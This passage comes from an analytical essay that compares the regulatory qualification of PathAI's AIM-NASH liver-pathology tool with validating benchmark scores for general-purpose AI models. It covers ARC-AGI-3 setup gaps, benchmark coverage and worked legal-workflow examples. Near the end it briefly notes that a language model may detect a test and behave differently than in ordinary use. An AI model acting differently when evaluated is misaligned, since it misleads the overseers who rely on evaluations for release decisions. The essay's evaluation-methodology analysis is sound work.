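Pathologists using the tool did better on inflammation and ballooning, the two features on which readers disagree most, and about the same on the others. The gain on inflammation may partly reflect weaker manual reading, because the tool's kappa was about the same as in the analytical study, while the individual readers' kappa had fallen from 0.40 to 0.30. PathAI attributed the fall to a larger and more varied set of biopsies and argued that poor manual reading could not explain the whole advantage. The EMA accepted the explanation.

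The last column shows that adding a pathologist barely changed the results, as expected from the one-point rule. One-point disagreements were common, at 15% to 22% of cases depending on the feature, but two-point differences occurred in less than 2%. The model therefore has a very strong influence on the final score, even though the COU describes it as an aid. The pathologist still matters for catching a bad slide or a second disease.

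The results were weaker in some of the categories that trials use. For separating fibrosis stages 0 and 1 from the rest, the confidence interval for the difference extended to −0.129, past the margin. Compared with individual readers, pathologists using the tool were better at recognizing stages 2 and 3 but worse at ruling them out. A trial that used the tool to enroll patients at those stages would probably admit more eligible patients, but also more ineligible ones. The study also had few samples of very mild disease, with fewer than 1% at fibrosis stage 0.

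A more basic problem, which the EMA raised, is that the main comparison was with individual pathologists, although the tool is meant to replace a panel. In an additional exploratory analysis, PathAI compared the tool's agreement with a panel to the agreement between two panels. The tool's agreement was somewhat lower, but within the margin. PathAI now relies on that result to advertise that the tool is "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists". The FDA makes a more modest claim, that the tool's agreement with expert consensus was similar to that of individual pathologists.

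### Agreement is not outcome

These studies support using the tool to produce the scores that experts would have produced. None of them followed patients to see who died or developed liver failure, so they don't show whether patients with better scores live longer. That link had not been established before AIM-NASH either. The Forum for Collaborative Research (2024) lists resolution of MASH and improvement in fibrosis as "reasonably likely" surrogate endpoints, not validated ones.

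Changing the scorer can change a trial's result. PathAI, which sells the tool, reports that WAYFIND, a phase 2 trial in patients with cirrhosis, missed its primary endpoint with manual scoring but would have met it with the tool, based on a comparison made after the fact. The EMA saw a similar reversal in an earlier trial, of the drug pegbelfermin. In a semaglutide trial, by contrast, the tool made the lower doses look less effective. The agency found no sign that the tool consistently favored drugs. When two ways of scoring disagree about whether a drug worked, deciding which is right would take evidence about what later happened to the patients, which a high kappa does not provide.

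The context of use also excludes routine diagnosis. PathAI states that the tool is "not for use in diagnostic procedures". Most of the biopsies came from volunteers in MASH trials, and a hospital would see more patients with mild disease and more with other conditions.

### A locked model

The European qualification applies only to the "locked" version of AIM-NASH, which PathAI has stopped training and which does not learn from the biopsies it scores. The kappas above were measured on this version and might not hold if the company retrained the model on new slides.

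Smaller changes are harder to classify. By the time of the opinion, PathAI had made several software updates and rated them all low-risk, in some cases after rechecking only a limited number of slides. The EMA agreed with those ratings but worried that minor changes could add up. It encouraged PathAI to improve the model but warned that major changes might require requalification.

The EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification (a "Qualification Variation"). Instead, any drug company that uses the tool must document every change since the qualification, even minor ones, in its own marketing application. This removes part of the benefit of qualification, because the company has to account for software it did not write. The EMA thinks that after several major changes, reviewing them within one drug's application could become impractical, and a new qualification might be easier.

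A locked model's performance may still change if laboratories change their stains or trials enroll different patients. PathAI plans to track how often pathologists disagree with the tool and to compare samples of its scores with a new consensus among pathologists. The EMA supports the plan but considers long-term monitoring of such models an unsolved scientific problem.

Another AI tool is at a much earlier stage. In June 2026, the FDA accepted a letter of intent for a digital liver model that predicts drug-induced liver injury, according to Reuters' *US FDA to review AI-based tool to predict drug-related liver damage* (2026). Acceptance admits the model to the agency's ISTAND pilot program for novel tools but does not qualify it.

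## Applying the idea to evaluations of general-purpose AI

AIM-NASH has one job, so its COU could describe that job in detail. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, have many uses, including drafting contracts, writing software and answering medical questions. Developers often report these models' performance as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, for example 500 programming problems and a program that checks the answers. Companies use the scores to choose a model, and developers use them to help decide whether a new model is safe to release. A score may be sufficient evidence for one of these decisions but not for the other.

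### Validity in educational testing

People who test students faced this problem long before AI. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two theorists of educational and psychological testing, held that validity is a property of a proposed interpretation or use of a score, not of the test. An English reading test may show how well ten-year-olds in Ohio read, but a score on the same test would be poor evidence of intelligence for a child who arrived from Brazil last month.

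Kane's method is to write out the assumptions that lead from a score to an interpretation or use of it, then look for evidence on each. Together, the assumptions and evidence form a validity argument. Kane warned that strong evidence for one part of the argument does not make up for weak evidence elsewhere, as Reynolds (2026) notes in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt this method to machine learning in four steps:

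1. Define the inference you want to draw from the score.
2. Specify the conditions under which it would hold.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Constrain the inference to what the evidence supports.

The idea can be applied to ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Reported error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and researchers took this as progress on recognizing images in general. That inference is justified only if the error rate holds for new images of the same kind and carries over to other image benchmarks, and if the benchmark captures what "image classification" means.

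When other researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse but finished in the same order. Other image datasets gave a similar result, with large drops in scores and stable rankings. The scoring rule was also generous, allowing a model five guesses per image, and about 20% of the images had more than one plausible label. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore give up the claim about error rates but keep the claim that models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other image benchmarks. That is enough to track progress in the field, but not to tell a carmaker how often a model will miss a pedestrian.

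These steps closely resemble the FDA's, including the option of narrowing the claim at the end. The main difference is that the FDA rates the risk before deciding how much evidence to ask for. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree that the consequences of an error should affect the standard of evidence, but they don't include a separate step for rating those consequences.

### Matching benchmarks to biomarkers

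The parts of a benchmark evaluation line up fairly well with those of biomarker qualification:

| Biomarker | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Measured value, such as the level of an enzyme | Score |
| Analytical validation: the test measures accurately and repeatably under a specified protocol | Reliable scoring: the grading is correct, and the same model gets about the same score again under the same settings |
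| Clinical validation: the result identifies or predicts the medical concept of interest | Prediction of real performance: models with higher scores do the actual work better |
| COU: how people will use the biomarker and for what decision | Intended decision: who will use the score, for which model and tools, and to decide what |

A benchmark can also fail in the way that premature heartbeats failed in the arrhythmia trials. Among existing models, those with higher scores may do better work. But if developers then train a model specifically to raise its score, the score can rise without the work improving. A buyer who relies on the score needs to know whether the work improved too.

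Analytical validation depends on the protocol, which can matter a great deal for AI models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The results page of ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3% on the foundation's standard setup.

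On the standard setup, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup uses the provider's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks down the scores of the previous version of the model by the level of reasoning effort testers selected. Those scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted setup. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Much of its apparent confusion came from test software settings that discarded its private reasoning after each move.

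Both scores can be correct. ARC Prize reports them separately because they are useful for different questions. Someone comparing models from several companies needs the score from the common interface, while a company that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own tools learns more from the score in the adapted setup. The European COU for AIM-NASH specifies a scanner for much the same reason. Even a perfect score supports only a limited conclusion because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not treat such a score as proof of general intelligence.

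### What benchmarks cover

A counterpart to clinical validation is harder to find in AI evaluations. Reynolds reports that Bean and colleagues (2025) documented weaknesses across 445 language-model benchmarks in construct validity, which is how well a test captures the ability it is supposed to measure.

In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches 70,000 individual test items from more than 20 benchmark suites. A user describes a task in plain words, and the tool returns the items that seem closest to it. The team then chose 20 broad skills, wrote six variants of each, and had a language model judge how many of the returned items were relevant.

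Of the items, 87% were relevant to writing a function in Python, 74% to writing one in C++, 29% in Java and 10% in Go. A company that writes its software in Go could therefore choose a model for its high "coding" score even though few of the tasks behind that score involved Go. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because ten practitioners who checked samples of the judge's work agreed with it only weakly to moderately on which items were more relevant. But the gap between Python and Go is very large, and an ordinary keyword search showed the same pattern of uneven coverage.

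The team also ranked eight models for a given use, first on an established test and then on items that the tool had found elsewhere. They kept only the uses for which people had rated the items at least partly relevant on average, and they allowed for the noise from using fewer items. The ranking stayed the same for some uses but shifted or even reversed for others. On questions about the Hindu religion, models at the top of a multiple-choice test fell nearly to the bottom when they had to complete passages of text. One passage was about how to study ancient Hinduism, which is arguably a different subject from knowing the gods. Both sets of items have the same label, so a buyer who saw only the label could pick the wrong model.

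### Two COU statements for one benchmark

Imagine a benchmark of 500 research tasks. In each task a model searches a large collection of documents and writes a report with citations, which experts then grade. A law firm and an AI developer both want to use the score. In the FDA's short format, their COU statements might read:

- **Law firm:** "A ranking measure to shortlist AI models for drafting memos on Ontario employment law, alongside a blind comparison of sample memos, where a lawyer checks every memo before use."
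- **Developer:** "A rule-out measure to conclude before release, together with tests by biologists, that a model cannot give a person without scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon."

| | Law firm | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| What the score must establish | Which models are better | That this model is below a fixed limit |
| Key evidence | Across several models, higher scores go with fewer defects in memos on the same requests | Models that give novices substantial help in controlled trials score above the limit |
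| Setup to test | The product the firm would license | The strongest setup a determined user could build |
| Error that matters most | A high-scoring model makes mistakes that the lawyers miss | A dangerous model scores below the limit |
| Milder error | The firm overlooks a slightly better model | The developer delays a harmless model |

The firm can accept scores that are all too low, as long as the order is right. For the developer, a score that is too low is the dangerous error. This can happen if, for example, the test software discards the model's reasoning, or the model refuses tasks that a persistent user could get it to do. If a rule-out test showed the same gap between setups as ARC-AGI-3 and the developer had set the limit at 80%, the model would pass on the standard setup and fail on the adapted one.

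In the FDA's terms, the decision consequence is much higher for the developer than for the firm. The model influence, here the weight of the benchmark score, depends on how thorough the biologists' tests are. If those tests are brief, the release decision is based mostly on a benchmark of general research skills, and the developer would need much stronger evidence of the benchmark's link to weapons than the firm needs for its shortlist.

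### Why two sound results may not chain

If the law firm combines two published studies instead of running its own, it can miss a serious defect, as Reynolds shows with a hypothetical example. In one study, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when given the relevant texts. In the other, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from an application that finds its own sources. Both results are sound, but suppose the application fails to find a controlling case, one that the court would have to follow, on 20% of requests. One memo in five would still have a serious defect, and neither study would reveal it, because the first didn't test searching and the lawyers in the second checked only the citations in front of them.

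To see whether the two studies can be joined, Reynolds recommends checking that they concern the same system, kind of cases, working conditions, outcome and period. In this example they do not, and careful reading is enough to find the problem.

Sometimes everything matches and the chain still breaks. Suppose one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and another finds that lawyers catch 90% of the defective drafts from those same systems on the same requests. If review adds no new defects, the firm needs this calculation for each system:

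P(defective memo) = P(defective draft) × P(lawyer misses the defect, given a defective draft from that system)

The review study gives only an average for the last term. The invented numbers below show what can happen when the systems make different kinds of mistakes.

| Per 1,000 requests | System A (higher score) | System B (lower score) |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 100 | 300 |
| Defective memos expected after review, using the 90% average | 10 | 30 |
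| Defective memos actually left after review | 35 | 5 |

System A's errors are mostly omitted cases, which lawyers often miss, while System B's are mostly invented citations, which lawyers almost always catch. The 90% figure is correct, since lawyers catch 360 of the 400 defective drafts, and the finding that A writes better drafts is also correct. But a firm that chose A would end up with seven times as many defective memos as one that chose B.

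Reynolds proposes that the firm test the whole workflow on its own requests. In the worked example, which also uses made-up results, the firm takes 200 past requests about termination clauses and 200 about how much notice a dismissed employee should get. Before seeing any output, two lawyers list the authorities each memo must cite. The firm will approve a use only if every citation in the reviewed memos can be traced and it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of them are defective.

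For termination clauses, 38 of the 200 drafts are defective before review and one is defective after it. The upper confidence limit is 2.35%, so the firm can approve this use. For notice periods, 18 memos are still defective after review, so that use fails. The firm also reruns the termination requests with irrelevant cases planted among the search results. Two of the 200 memos are then defective after review, and that one extra defective memo raises the upper limit to 3.11%, which leaves approval undecided.

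This study replaces the original benchmark for this decision, and the firm no longer needs to know whether the model is good at "legal reasoning" in general. The study does not validate the benchmark, because it tests only one system and so cannot show whether higher scores go with fewer defects.

Some vendors have made unsupported inferences of this kind. They advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues in which the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

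### Where the analogy strains

A COU is specific to a decision, so whoever makes the decision can write it. The developer of a general-purpose model therefore does not have to list every use in advance, which nobody could do. The law firm knows which memos it wants. It needs enough detail from the developer to judge whether the benchmark is relevant, including results on individual items, because averages can hide changes in those results. Reynolds describes a set of 32 comparisons in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The median change in the average score was under one percentage point, but scores on individual items typically moved by nearly seven points.

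There is also a good case for broad capability tests. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that users care about particular tasks, but a practical test has to be informative about many tasks at once. A firm with 30 models to choose from cannot run a 400-request study on each, but a broad score may be good enough to pick the few it will test. A developer could likewise use a jump in a broad score as a signal to run more expensive safety tests. Shortlisting models and tracking progress are both good contexts of use. The claim that a score measures a general ability such as reasoning is much harder to justify. Freiesleben and Zezulka want that claim to rest on a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to others, which they think is hard to find for language models.

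Another difficulty is that models change quickly. ARC Prize lists results for GPT-6 on September 2, 2026, for GPT-6.1 on September 29 and for GPT-6.2 on November 17. By comparison, the FDA took almost two years to decide on the final package for a single liver enzyme. Reynolds suggests that a firm either freeze its system, much as PathAI locked AIM-NASH, or decide beforehand which changes will trigger a retest. Retesting seems more realistic for most firms, since freezing means giving up improvements. A firm that retests can reuse its requests and lists of authorities, which saves work. But if it keeps adjusting its instructions to the model until the model does well on those same 400 requests, they no longer provide an independent test.

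Catastrophic risks are a more serious problem for the analogy. The arrhythmia trials could count deaths, but no developer can validate a test against catastrophes that have not happened. Counting failures in ordinary trials does not help much either. If a model causes no harm in 300 independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of harm is still about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

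A developer can instead test for an ability that the catastrophe would require. For example, it could test whether novices do better at difficult but harmless laboratory work with the model's help. If the model makes no difference, that is evidence against the risk. Experts must still judge whether the result would hold for work on a weapon, so the test is more like a candidate surrogate endpoint than a validated one. A developer should probably not base a release decision on it alone.

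A language model may detect signs of a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use, a problem that does not arise when measuring a liver enzyme. Evaluators can make their tests look more like ordinary use. They can also compare test results with the model's behavior after release, but that comparison comes too late to inform the release decision.

No regulator qualifies AI evaluations the way the FDA qualifies biomarkers, but a developer can state a COU without a regulator. Under the FDA's draft guidance, companies write the COU for their own AI models, and most biomarkers gain acceptance through a single company's application. An AI developer could publish a COU for every score it relies on in a release decision, and customers could ask for one. But drug regulators can also refuse a claim. The EMA made PathAI justify its COU and revise it before qualifying the tool. If an AI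 developer writes the COU, runs the tests and approves the result itself, nobody else is there to make it narrow the claim, and it usually has a commercial reason to keep the claim broad.
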